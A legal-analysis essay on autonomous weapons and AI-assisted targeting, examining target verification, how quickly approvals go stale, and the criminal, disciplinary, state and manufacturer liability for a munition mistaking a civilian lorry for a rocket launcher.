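| Individuation | The weapon confirms one radar and strikes at once | The weapon picks a vehicle, tracks it and confirms the match before striking |

In the last row, too, the weapon alone decides which object to hit. But the Harpy confirms a radar by its hostile signal, which is the feature that defines the category, while the SPICE-type system relies on proxies for the legally relevant features. Version A has the same weakness, because the munition looks for a launcher's shape and heat, but the launcher is a lawful target because of its rockets.

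Sari also warns that a learning system could alter the legal characterisation people made before launch, if it changed its own target profile or lowered the certainty it required. A munition that learned from a few attacks to ignore the angle of the tubes might start treating lorries carrying pipes as launchers, so the commander's approval would cover a category of target the commander had never considered.

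Verification also affects the other precautions. Before the munition finds a vehicle, nobody knows who will be standing beside it, so planners can't finish assessing whether the harm would be proportionate. Sari gives them three options. The weapon could send its information to a human, which takes time. It could assess proportionality itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply and that current AI isn't sophisticated enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. Breaking off might not save the lorry driver in version A, because a munition that misidentifies the lorry as a launcher may also misidentify its driver as a soldier.

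### Objections to both positions

Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that its position would make every weapon that chooses its own targets unlawful, if only humans may make legal determinations and verification requires one about the actual vehicle. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. The ICRC could reply that the commander judges the whole set of possible strikes, and that the law requires only what is feasible. That reply is reasonable where every plausible match is a tank. On a road used by both tanks and lorries, however, the commander has judged the risk of hitting a lorry but has not ensured that every possible strike will be lawful.

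Sari's position has a different problem. In version A, the same match selects the vehicle and counts as part of its verification, so nothing independent tests the match. We wouldn't say that an analyst had verified a target if they approved it because they had nominated it themselves. A munition also can't owe a legal duty. Sari agrees that the planners remain bound after activation, but by then nobody in version A can intervene. The planners must therefore ask before launch whether the munition will identify vehicles well enough in this valley for the next two hours, which is almost the assessment the ICRC requires.

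The main practical disagreement between Sari and the ICRC is over what commanders may do once they have made that assessment. Sari would let a machine perform all four elements if it could verify targets with enough certainty and its military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would not let a machine make the legal determination.

Even so, they may agree that somebody should look at the lorry in version A when the radio link works and the brigade has a few minutes. Either of two arguments supports this. Sari argues that if humans can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the law requires them to be involved, other things being equal. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse failing to take a precaution that another feasible weapon would have allowed.

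Boulanin and colleagues found a similar overlap at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm. Some experts thought that better technology could eventually remove the legal obstacles to autonomy, while others thought the law would always require human judgement about an attack. Both groups accepted the need to control how people use the weapon and the environment it operates in, for example by keeping civilians away, and to let people supervise it.

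### The United States and the treaty talks

The United States opposes any fixed standard of human control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the phrase "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement and that responsibility stays with people.

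A flexible standard makes sense because assessments of incoming missiles and of road traffic become outdated at different speeds. But a commander who approves a search in good faith needs to know when to check again, and the proposed wording doesn't help with that. The Pentagon's law of war manual is more useful because the first precaution it lists, as Sari notes, is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target, which gives the commander a specific check to repeat.

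A treaty is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations in November. Jurist also attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to American opposition.

### The same approval six hours later

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. Suppose the brigade has a better munition than the one in version A. It recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. The commander authorises a battery to send these munitions over a large area from noon until 8 pm and to attack everything they identify as a launcher.

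At noon, the area contains 10 launchers and 50 civilian lorries. If the munitions examined each vehicle once, they would attack an average of 9.5 launchers and 0.5 lorries. About 5 per cent of attacks (0.5 of 10) would therefore be on lorries.

By six o'clock, the enemy has withdrawn most of its launchers and families are fleeing a nearby town by lorry, so the area now contains 2 launchers and 400 lorries. The munitions still mistake only one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, but they would attack an average of 1.9 launchers and 4 lorries. About 68 per cent of attacks would be wrong (4 of 5.9), although neither the munitions nor the approval has changed.

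If the numbers change at a steady rate, the situation at three o'clock is already much worse than at noon.

| Time | Launchers present | Lorries present | Launchers attacked | Lorries attacked | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3 pm | 6 | 225 | 5.7 | 2.25 | 28% |
| 6 pm | 2 | 400 | 1.9 | 4 | 68% |

With *q* lorries for each launcher, the share of attacks that are wrong is

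0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + 0.95).

Success can therefore also make an approval less valid. If the brigade destroyed 8 of the 10 launchers and the 50 lorries stayed, about 21 per cent of further attacks would be wrong, four times the share at noon. A better munition would help, but to bring the share back down to 5 per cent at six o'clock, it could mistake only one lorry in 4,000 for a launcher.

The figures also show how the legal standards differ. At noon, the chance that at least one of the 50 lorries triggers an attack is already about 40 per cent, if the errors are independent. The ICRC would probably call the operation indiscriminate from the start. Norway's standard requires only that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, and the average attack would meet it until shortly before five o'clock. A commander who would accept no more than 10 per cent wrong attacks would have to stop at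 about 12.46. Norway didn't write its standard for averages like these, and an attack that meets it may still be disproportionate. But commanders need to choose an acceptable level of error to work out when to check again.

### Operating limits and reassessment

The time limit on a munition's search should depend on how quickly the area could change, not on how long its battery lets it search. In this example, a limit of 45 minutes would keep wrong attacks below 10 per cent. If large numbers of people might leave the town by road at any moment, 45 minutes could be too long.

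A limit based on traffic would be more precise. Wrong attacks reach 10 per cent at about 10.5 lorries per launcher, so the commander could accept about 105 lorries with 10 launchers in the area, but only about 21 with 2 launchers. Where there is no radio link, engineers could build in a cruder limit that disarms the munition after it has detected 20 vehicles that don't match its profile. If it counted the same lorry twice, it would disarm too early rather than too late.

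Limiting the number of attacks reduces the total harm but doesn't make each attack more likely to hit the right target. At six o'clock, with a limit of three attacks, the munitions would still hit about two lorries on average. A smaller search area could do both, if it left out the main road and kept the tracks where launchers hide.

When the time limit expires, the commander needs new information before renewing the approval. Staff should count the traffic again, estimate how many launchers remain, and check what the earlier attacks actually hit. If the commander renews the approval because nobody has reported a problem, the time limit is extended without anyone checking whether the original judgement still holds. The battery could also keep flights short and get a new approval before each one, so that the commander reconsiders the operation regularly even if nobody can contact a munition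 in flight.

The age of the information matters as well as the age of the approval. In the original version A, the drone stopped watching the road at 1330, but the munition could attack until 1600. By then, the commander's latest information about the traffic would have been two and a half hours old.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it is apparent that they are not aiming at a military objective, or that they would cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC infers that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own.

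Suppose a scout reports at three o'clock that families are fleeing in lorries. If the munitions have a radio link, the commander must use it to stop the munitions. If they don't, the law doesn't require the commander to recall those already flying, because that is impossible. The commander can still refuse to launch any more, and perhaps have troops stop the lorries at a bridge.

But the duty to take precautions also covers the commander's choice of a munition that nobody could recall. The ICRC argues that attackers may sometimes have to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't. The commander would have a good justification if the enemy was jamming every link and the launchers were about to fire, but not if a munition with a working link was available in the same store.

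A commander also cannot avoid the duty by refusing to hear reports. Attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch of the attack and, as far as feasible, during it. If the staff had a drone free to watch the road and left it on the ground, an investigator could reasonably ask why the danger to the lorries hadn't become apparent.

### The same duties under live approval

The officer in version B has the same duties as the commander in version A but can look at an actual vehicle. The drone and software gather much of the information, and the officer decides how far to trust it and whether the vehicle is a lawful target. The officer must also check that the coordinates in the strike order belong to the vehicle in the video. If they belong to the next one in the queue, the strike will hit the wrong vehicle even if the officer identified the one in the video correctly.

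When most of a system's recommendations are wrong, an officer who checks each vehicle can still approve many wrong strikes. Suppose the system in the calculation only recommends targets, and an officer must approve each strike. At six o'clock, 4 of its 5.9 recommended targets would be lorries. An officer who caught 80 per cent of these errors and rejected no launchers would still approve 0.8 wrong strikes out of 2.7, or about 30 per cent. To bring the share of wrong strikes back to its noon level of 5 per cent, the officer would have to catch 97.5 per cent of the errors.

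Unlike the munition, the officer can realise after seeing three lorries full of families in a row that the situation has changed, and ask the commander to stop the search. This works only if the officer is allowed to question the whole operation as well as reject single targets, and has enough time to consider the pictures together.

Live approval also goes out of date, though usually in minutes rather than hours. Suppose the video is one minute old, the officer takes two minutes to decide, and the missile flies for three. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 4 kilometres in those six minutes, and a missile aimed at its old position could hit someone else. If the crew can divert the missile after launch, the duty to cancel the attack continues during the flight, so someone has to keep watching the road.

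## When commanders, operators and developers are criminally liable

An honest mistake about the pipe lorry is probably not a war crime, and even a careless one usually falls short of the guilty state of mind that international criminal law requires. Courts have had little chance to decide how the rules apply to AI. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) found that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting.

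A commander can be criminally liable for personally committing, ordering or assisting a crime, or, under command responsibility, for crimes that subordinates committed. Operators and engineers seldom have subordinates, so they are usually liable only for their own crimes.

### A person's own crime

The prohibited act most relevant to the launcher case is directing an attack against civilians. Neither the operator in version A nor the officer in version B meant to do that, since both were trying to hit launchers. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether the law can treat a weapon's strike as the act of its user. According to Bo, it is still unclear whether the law can do so when the strike results from a software failure.

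Even when the act is clear, the state of mind required for criminal liability is often missing. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, points out that this can happen whether an algorithm carries out the attack or a human attacks in reliance on one. Having an officer approve each target therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will be criminally liable for a mistake.

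The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a demanding standard for criminal intent. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise (text reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*). People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) reports that the court's appeals judges have read this as virtual certainty. Recklessness, which means foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the *Katanga* case, in which the ICC declined to lower the standard.

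Additional Protocol I is less demanding about intent. It treats "wilfully" making civilians the object of an attack as a grave breach, and the ICRC's commentary on the protocol says that "wilfully" includes recklessness. In 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted this reading when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges said that negligence was not enough. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the protocol's crime requires a death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the attack even if it causes neither.

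In version A, the munition had about a 36 per cent chance of killing a lorry driver on the busy road. A commander who knew this and went ahead was taking a serious risk but was far from certain to kill a civilian, so the ICC would be very unlikely to convict. But a court that accepts recklessness could convict if it found that the commander understood and accepted the risk. The prosecution would have a much weaker case on the quiet road, where the risk was 5 per cent, though I know of no tribunal that has set a percentage threshold.

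A commander who authorises many attacks together can be almost certain that civilians will be hit, without knowing which ones. In the earlier eight-hour operation, with 400 lorries in the area by six o'clock and a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one attack on a lorry was about 98 per cent, if the errors were independent. Even if the commander knew this, it might not prove the crime of attacking civilians, because the commander wanted to hit launchers and Bo cites a decision in *Katanga* as requiring direct intent. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under another crime in the Rome Statute, launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

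Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the mental element of the crime. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, says that a mistake can excuse only if a reasonable commander could have made it after taking all feasible precautions. Article 32 contains no such condition. An officer in version B who sincerely but foolishly believed that the lorry was a launcher didn't intend to attack a civilian. The more foolish the belief, though, the harder it will be to persuade a court that the officer really held it.

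A commander can also be guilty when the operator is innocent. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Suppose the commander knew that only civilian lorries were using the valley, wanted to stop them, and told the operator that they were launchers. The commander would be guilty of a war crime, while the operator would have a good defence. If the operator knew the truth, the commander's order would be no defence, because Article 33 protects subordinates only if they didn't know the order was unlawful and it wasn't manifestly unlawful.

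The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* examines whether people commit a crime if they fail to stop a weapon that was programmed to attack tanks but instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Opinio Juris suggests that liability for failing to act is limited to crimes defined by their result. A supervisor who let the attack continue might therefore be guilty of the protocol's crime in a legal system that treats omissions like acts, but would be harder to convict under the Rome Statute. This matters most for weapons with a veto window, because their supervisors allow an attack by doing nothing.

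Developers are the hardest to prosecute. Spadaro notes that a prosecutor must show, besides the developer's state of mind, that the law of war applied at the relevant time, that the crime was connected to an armed conflict, and that the developer's conduct helped to cause it. An engineer who wrote the launcher profile in peacetime, years before the war, could contest all three. The ICC also requires that a person who assists a crime did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who altered the profile during the war so that the munition would attack ambulances could be guilty, but one who forgot to test it on lorries carrying pipes would not be.

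### Two meanings of command responsibility

In everyday military usage, commanders answer for whatever their units do, even if nobody has committed a crime, as the Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan did. Spadaro mentions that James Kraska calls this broader idea "command accountability" and includes administrative measures as well as criminal punishment. Using that term would prevent much confusion.

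In criminal law, command responsibility is much narrower. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces concerned, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
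- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Civilian superiors, such as defence officials, have more protection. They must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Additional Protocol I contains similar rules. Article 86 makes superiors responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they didn't take all feasible measures within their power to stop or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to teach their subordinates the law, prevent and report breaches, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

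"Should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than virtual certainty, which helps explain why people hope to use command responsibility for autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows how easily the term's legal and everyday meanings get mixed up. It says the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but then calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable when they should have known that a system was likely to misidentify civilians. The first claim is correct in criminal law, but the second holds only in the everyday sense, or if a human subordinate also commits a crime.

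Diplomats use a third, similar-sounding phrase. An April 2026 text from the chair of the UN expert group, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, calls on states to operate autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control". The phrase concerns how armed forces organise themselves, so a state could comply fully without making any commander criminally liable for a machine's error.

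### Why a machine's error does not fit

Spadaro argues that the munition in version A can't be the commander's subordinate because the law is meant for relationships between people. In the *Bemba* case, ICC judges listed signs of effective control, including the power to give orders, ensure compliance, and promote, remove or discipline members of a force. A commander can limit where a munition flies, but can't teach it the law or threaten it with punishment.

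According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue instead, in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because the commander can direct it, restrict it to an area or withdraw it. She replies that commanders can do all this with any weapon, yet nobody treats ordinary weapons as subordinates. The duty to punish is an even bigger obstacle to this comparison, because commanders must discipline offenders or refer them to the authorities, and they can't do either with a weapon.

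The munition also hasn't committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the prohibited act alone should be enough to make the commander liable. They reason that if a commander can be liable for failing to prevent a killing by a soldier who escapes conviction because of a mental illness, a machine's lack of guilt shouldn't protect the commander either. Spadaro answers that an excuse like the soldier's is exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. In her view, somebody must commit the underlying crime in full.

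I think Spadaro is right about the current law. The Rome Statute requires its definitions of crimes to be read strictly and not extended by analogy, and treating a munition as a member of the "forces" would be such an extension. Her argument also protects commanders in version B. If the officer approved the strike because of an honest mistake, the officer committed no crime, so the brigade commander could not be liable for the strike under Article 28.

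### What command responsibility still covers

Human subordinates can misuse an autonomous weapon just as they can misuse a rifle. An operator in the brigade who deliberately sends munitions after civilian lorries to frighten drivers off the road commits a war crime. A commander who hears about it and does nothing can also be liable. The same applies in version B if an officer approves strikes on targets that the software has labelled as launchers but the officer knows are civilians.

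According to Spadaro, the duty to prevent crimes means that commanders should make sure operators understand how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to switch it off. Commanders should also set limits on where and when operators may use it, and get reports on its attacks. After a malfunction, they might have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have fixed it.

When the weapon first malfunctions, the operator probably lacks the state of mind for a war crime, so the commander isn't liable for one either. After that, both know about the problem. If the operator later uses the faulty weapon with the required state of mind, and the commander knew or should have known that this would happen, the commander could be liable for not preventing it.

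The US Army lawyer Miller argues in *Command Responsibility* that a weapon's unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time, and that commanders who fail to investigate and keep using the weapon could be criminally liable. His point about investigation is sensible, since a commander can't prevent a fault that nobody has looked into. Commanders also have to seek out reasonably available information and can't accept a superior's assurance that a weapon is reliable if they should know better.

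But Miller makes liability look easier to establish than it is. A munition that once mistook pipes for rocket tubes may later fail in an unrelated way, perhaps because of snow or a software update, and the second failure could be as unforeseeable as the first. The report of the first failure also has to reach the next brigade. Even a commander who ignores a known fault isn't liable under Article 28 unless a human subordinate commits a crime. In most such cases, the prosecutor would have to argue that the commander's own decision was reckless, which is a separate charge with its own legal test.

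### Proposals to extend liability to procurement and testing

Commanders can't train the autonomous weapons they use, so some lawyers want to hold the people who approved the weapons liable. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls his proposal procurement responsibility. He points out that an army normally relies on commanders to train and discipline soldiers, and that the threat of punishment gives commanders a reason to do it well. Developers and testers do the equivalent work for an autonomous weapon before it reaches the field. Corn would therefore hold the official who approved the weapon liable, rather than technicians or legal advisers, if it later caused a violation and the review process had been objectively inadequate.

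The proposal would give officials a strong incentive to demand better tests. In version A, an official who knew of this liability would be more likely to ask whether anyone had tested the munition against a lorry carrying pipes. The proposal would also focus liability on the people who could correct the fault for every brigade at once.

Corn concedes that the present doctrine doesn't support his proposal, because procurement officials seldom command anyone. Lawmakers could in principle change that by amending the Rome Statute or agreeing a new treaty. Spadaro doubts that extending the doctrine would be necessary or useful. In her view, applying it where no human subordinate had committed a crime would punish commanders for negligence and conflict with the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt. A similar objection applies to Corn's proposal, under which officials could be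 convicted of a war crime for approving inadequate tests.

Corn also assumes that a field commander has almost no influence over whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law. But in the launcher case, the commander chose the road, and the risk to drivers depended heavily on the traffic there. Moving liability to the procurement official could give the commander less reason to check the traffic.

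A separate offence of approving a weapon without adequate tests would avoid some of these problems. The official would be guilty of a bad review rather than of attacking civilians, and the commander's liability would not change. Gaeta, whom Bo quotes, discusses the related possibility that individuals could be criminally responsible for serious violations of the duty to review new weapons. Such an offence would still need a clear standard for adequate testing. Otherwise, officials could be prosecuted for a fault that seemed obvious only afterwards.

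Bo would rather rethink the crimes themselves. She expects courts to give more weight to failures of supervision and to whether people could foresee the risk of harm. This would expose more of the people who build and use AI systems to criminal liability, but it might also put the blame on the wrong ones. She cites aviation research that found pilots were still blamed for accidents even as automated systems took over more control of the flight. A lower standard of guilt could likewise put the blame on the officer in version B, who is easy to identify because their name is on the approval.

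A standard based on accepting a risk might also apply to fewer people than its supporters hope. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of earlier work by Bo, reports that such a standard would often not be met when humans and machines select targets together, because working with the machine changes what people are aware of. An officer with strong automation bias may sincerely believe that the software is always right, and so accept no risk because they see none. A more thoughtful colleague who has doubts but approves anyway may be guilty of recklessness.

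### Military discipline

Military law can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice covers disobeying orders or regulations and dereliction of duty, which can be wilful or negligent. To prove dereliction, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it properly, but need not show that the accused wanted to hurt a civilian or realised that it might happen. In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently.

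As Spadaro notes, international law doesn't make it a crime merely to neglect the precautions required before an attack, although the state may be responsible for it. Disciplinary law can cover some of these failures, including the most likely ones in the launcher case. An operator who activates the munition after the permitted time has disobeyed an order, and an officer who approves a strike without opening the picture may be derelict. Miller gives the example of a senior commander who faces discipline for not training subordinates properly in what a weapon can and can't do.

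More serious charges are possible if someone dies. US military law includes involuntary manslaughter, which can rest on culpable negligence, and negligent homicide, which requires only a lack of ordinary care. But the prosecutor must also prove that the killing was unlawful, and military courts would have to allow for the danger and confusion of combat. Commanders often prefer measures that need no trial, such as a reprimand, a minor punishment or removal from a post.

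Disciplinary action depends on clear duties. If the brigade's rules require an officer to replay the video before approving a strike, an investigator can check whether the officer did it. An officer who is required only to exercise appropriate judgement can claim that a glance was appropriate. The Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide had no published procedure, so it would have been hard to prove that the commander had neglected one.

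The sample order for version A has a similar weakness. It instructs the operator not to activate the munition "if you learn of civilian traffic on the road", but doesn't require the operator to ask. An operator who never asked could claim to have obeyed the order. Adding "Check with the intelligence staff immediately before activation" would protect drivers and make it clear whom to discipline if nobody checked.

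Discipline has drawbacks too. An armed force that disciplines its own members may be lenient, especially if a thorough investigation would embarrass senior officers. The driver's family may also find a conviction for dereliction inadequate, because it is for failing to do a job rather than for the driver's death. Most civilian developers aren't subject to military law, so they are more likely to face dismissal, or a charge such as fraud if they lied about test results.

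### The launcher case under four assumptions

The table gives the likely results for the lorry driver's death. "Recklessness" means a conviction is possible only in a court that accepts recklessness. Each result assumes that nobody wanted to kill civilians.

| Assumption | Commander | Operator in A, approving officer in B | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error unforeseeable:** A | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
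| **Error unforeseeable:** B | Not liable | Not liable if the officer checked properly | Not liable |
| **Commander warned:** A | Recklessness; discipline likely | Not liable unless also warned | Not liable if the warning was accurate |
| **Commander warned:** B | Discipline likely; recklessness harder to prove | Not liable unless also warned | Not liable if the warning was accurate |
| **Limits exceeded:** A | Discipline if the commander tolerated it | Discipline if the operator broke the limits | Possible fraud charge if the developer hid a known fault |
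| **Limits exceeded:** B | Discipline if the commander tolerated it | Discipline; recklessness if the officer knew of the danger | Usually not liable |
| **Approver did not look:** A (no approver) | Discipline if the commander signed without reading | Discipline if the operator skipped a required check | Not liable |
| **Approver did not look:** B | Discipline if the commander tolerated it | Discipline likely; recklessness possible | Not liable |

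**The error was unforeseeable.** Suppose low sun on wet pipes produces a heat pattern that no reasonable test would have included. Nobody in version A could have known about it, so nobody is guilty or derelict. In version B, the result also depends on what the video showed. If the pipes were plainly visible, the officer could have caught the error even though nobody could have predicted it.

**The commander had been warned.** Suppose the commander knows from a test report that the profile confuses lorries carrying pipes with launchers, and also knows that such lorries use the valley. In version A, the commander sends the munition anyway without telling the operator. The commander probably still lacks the near-certainty that the ICC requires, but a court that accepts recklessness would have a real case to consider. In version B, the commander could argue that an officer was there to catch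 the error. That argument is reasonable only if the commander passed on the warning, because otherwise the officer wouldn't have known to look for pipes. The developers who wrote an accurate report are the least exposed to liability, which gives engineers a good reason to put warnings in writing.

**The operating limits were exceeded.** An attack outside the limits isn't a war crime for that reason alone, since a launcher beyond the quarry would still be a lawful target. Liability depends on how the limits were exceeded and what the person responsible knew. If the munition flew on past 1600 because its clock failed, the operator did nothing wrong. If the operator activated it at 1500 instead of by 1410, the operator disobeyed the order, but would risk a criminal charge only if they also knew that lorries were likely to be there. In version B, an officer who approved a target inside the off-limits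 village should expect discipline, and would be more likely to face a recklessness charge if the order had explained that families were sheltering there. The commander could be criminally liable under Article 28 only if the operator or officer had committed a crime and the commander knew or should have known about it.

**The approver did not look.** In version B, the officer clicks "approve" without opening the picture. A conviction at the ICC is unlikely, because not looking doesn't show that the officer knew the driver was a civilian. The case for recklessness depends on what the officer knew about the software. Suppose the officer had been told that one recommendation in ten was wrong, and approved 40 in a night without looking. If the errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one wrong strike would be about 98.5 per cent. A prosecutor could use that pattern as evidence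 that the officer didn't care who was hit. But if the charge concerned only the strike on the lorry, the defence would point out that the risk of error was 10 per cent.

Version A has no approver. The closest equivalent is a commander who signs the order without reading the traffic report, or an operator who skips a required check before activation. Both could face discipline. A commander who signed unread orders every day would be harder to defend than one who did it once, but a war crimes prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew about the danger to civilians.

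## What the state and the manufacturer answer for

The lorry driver's family may never learn who signed the order or approved the strike, and a court may find that nobody committed a crime. The family might still have a claim against the state whose army killed him, or against the company that built the munition or the software. These claims don't require any individual to be guilty of a crime, but they are hard to win.

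### How an army's acts become the state's

The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, are the usual statement of the rules. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

In the launcher case, the strike is easy to attribute to the state. An army is an organ of the state, so what its members do on duty counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The strike would still be the state's conduct if the operator activated the munition later than the order allowed. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I goes further and makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Many lawyers think this includes what soldiers do for private reasons.

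Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty, or even find out which soldier made the mistake. This helps when a dozen people each contributed a little to the error, as may have happened with the launcher profile.

Attribution works the same way in both versions because members of the armed forces put the munition to use, even if it "acted" by itself in version A. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in its 2022 report that states are responsible for what their armed forces do with such weapons.

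Breach is harder to show, because a civilian's death isn't enough by itself. If low sun on wet pipes caused the munition's error, and the army had tested the munition and used it carefully, the state probably hasn't breached the law. But a state can breach the law even when no individual has committed a war crime. The commander who knew that the munition had a 36 per cent chance of killing a lorry driver would probably not be convicted at the ICC, but the state would still struggle to show that the commander had taken every feasible precaution. The state would have similar difficulty in version B if the officer had approved the strike without opening the picture.

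### Why victims seldom receive compensation

A state that breaches the law owes full reparation, which can include money, but it traditionally owes this to the victim's state rather than to the victim. The driver's government would therefore have to make the claim, and it may have lost the war or have little interest in the driver. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Even a successful claim may produce no money. In 2009, an arbitration commission ordered Eritrea and Ethiopia each to pay the other more than $160 million for breaches during their 1998–2000 war, and there is no sign that either has paid.

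If the family sued in their own country, the foreign state could generally claim immunity for what its forces did in an armed conflict. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, when it ruled that Italy had violated it by letting Italians sue Germany over massacres and forced labour in the Second World War, even though Germany admitted the crimes.

If the family sued in the attacker's courts, the result would depend on that country's law. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country.

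That often leaves only a voluntary payment, which expresses sympathy without admitting fault. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these payments, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020. The sums are also small. During the Iraq war, the usual maximum for a death was $2,500.

These obstacles exist whether a munition or an officer picked out the lorry, and the family may not know which did.

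### War torts

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.) Ordinary law already treats some dangerous activities this way. For example, a company that blasts rock may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls however careful it was.

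Under such a scheme, the driver's family would have to show only that he was a civilian and that the state's attack killed him. They wouldn't need the test reports, the commander's order or the officer's screen, all of which the army would probably keep secret. The state would also have a reason to reduce errors that break no rule. In the earlier eight-hour operation, the munitions would hit an average of 0.5 lorries if they examined every vehicle at noon, and 4 at six o'clock. If the state owed $100,000 for each driver, its expected bill would rise from $50,000 to $400,000, and it might have the traffic counted again to avoid that increase.

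One objection is that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, since $400,000 is less than the price of many guided missiles. The scheme would therefore have to leave prosecutions and the existing rules on state responsibility in place, as Crootof intends. An enemy could also hide launchers among civilians and leave the attacker to pay for the harm to them. A claims body could divide the cost between the two sides, but it would then have to investigate who was at fault, which the scheme is supposed to avoid.

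Crootof's earlier article, from 2016, concentrated on autonomous weapons. If states had to pay only for those, an army could avoid paying for version A by adding an officer who clicked "approve" every time. It might do this even where the munition alone would make fewer mistakes, as could happen on a quiet road. Covering all weapons, as the 2022 proposal does, removes this incentive but makes the scheme far more expensive.

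States that resist new limits on weapons are unlikely to accept an automatic duty to pay for using them. A government could still adopt much of the idea in its own law, for instance by replacing voluntary payments with an entitlement to fixed amounts.

### What shields manufacturers in US law

People can normally sue a manufacturer whose defective product injures them. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gave military suppliers in the United States an extra defence. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government can't be sued for choosing a design, so the company that builds it should sometimes be protected too.

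The U.S. Supreme Court restated the conditions for the government contractor defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about the equipment's dangers. The defence generally doesn't cover stock models or defects the specifications didn't address.

The launcher case could turn out differently depending on what caused the error.

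| Cause of the error | Would the *Boyle* defence probably work? |
|---|---|
| The Army specified the launcher profile after the manufacturer warned that it could match pipes | Yes |
| The Army specified the range and warhead but left the profile to the manufacturer | No, unless the Army properly reviewed and approved the profile |
| The munition's clock failed, so it searched past the time limit in its specification | No |
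| The manufacturer knew about the pipes and didn't tell the Army | No |
| Headquarters bought ordinary commercial software to recognise vehicles | No |

The second case will often be the difficult one, because engineers may train a profile from thousands of pictures without anyone writing down how it should treat pipes. Lower courts have held that government approval protects the supplier only if the government reviewed the design in substance. A supplier would therefore have a better defence if Pentagon reviewers had examined the profile's errors than if they had only signed the file.

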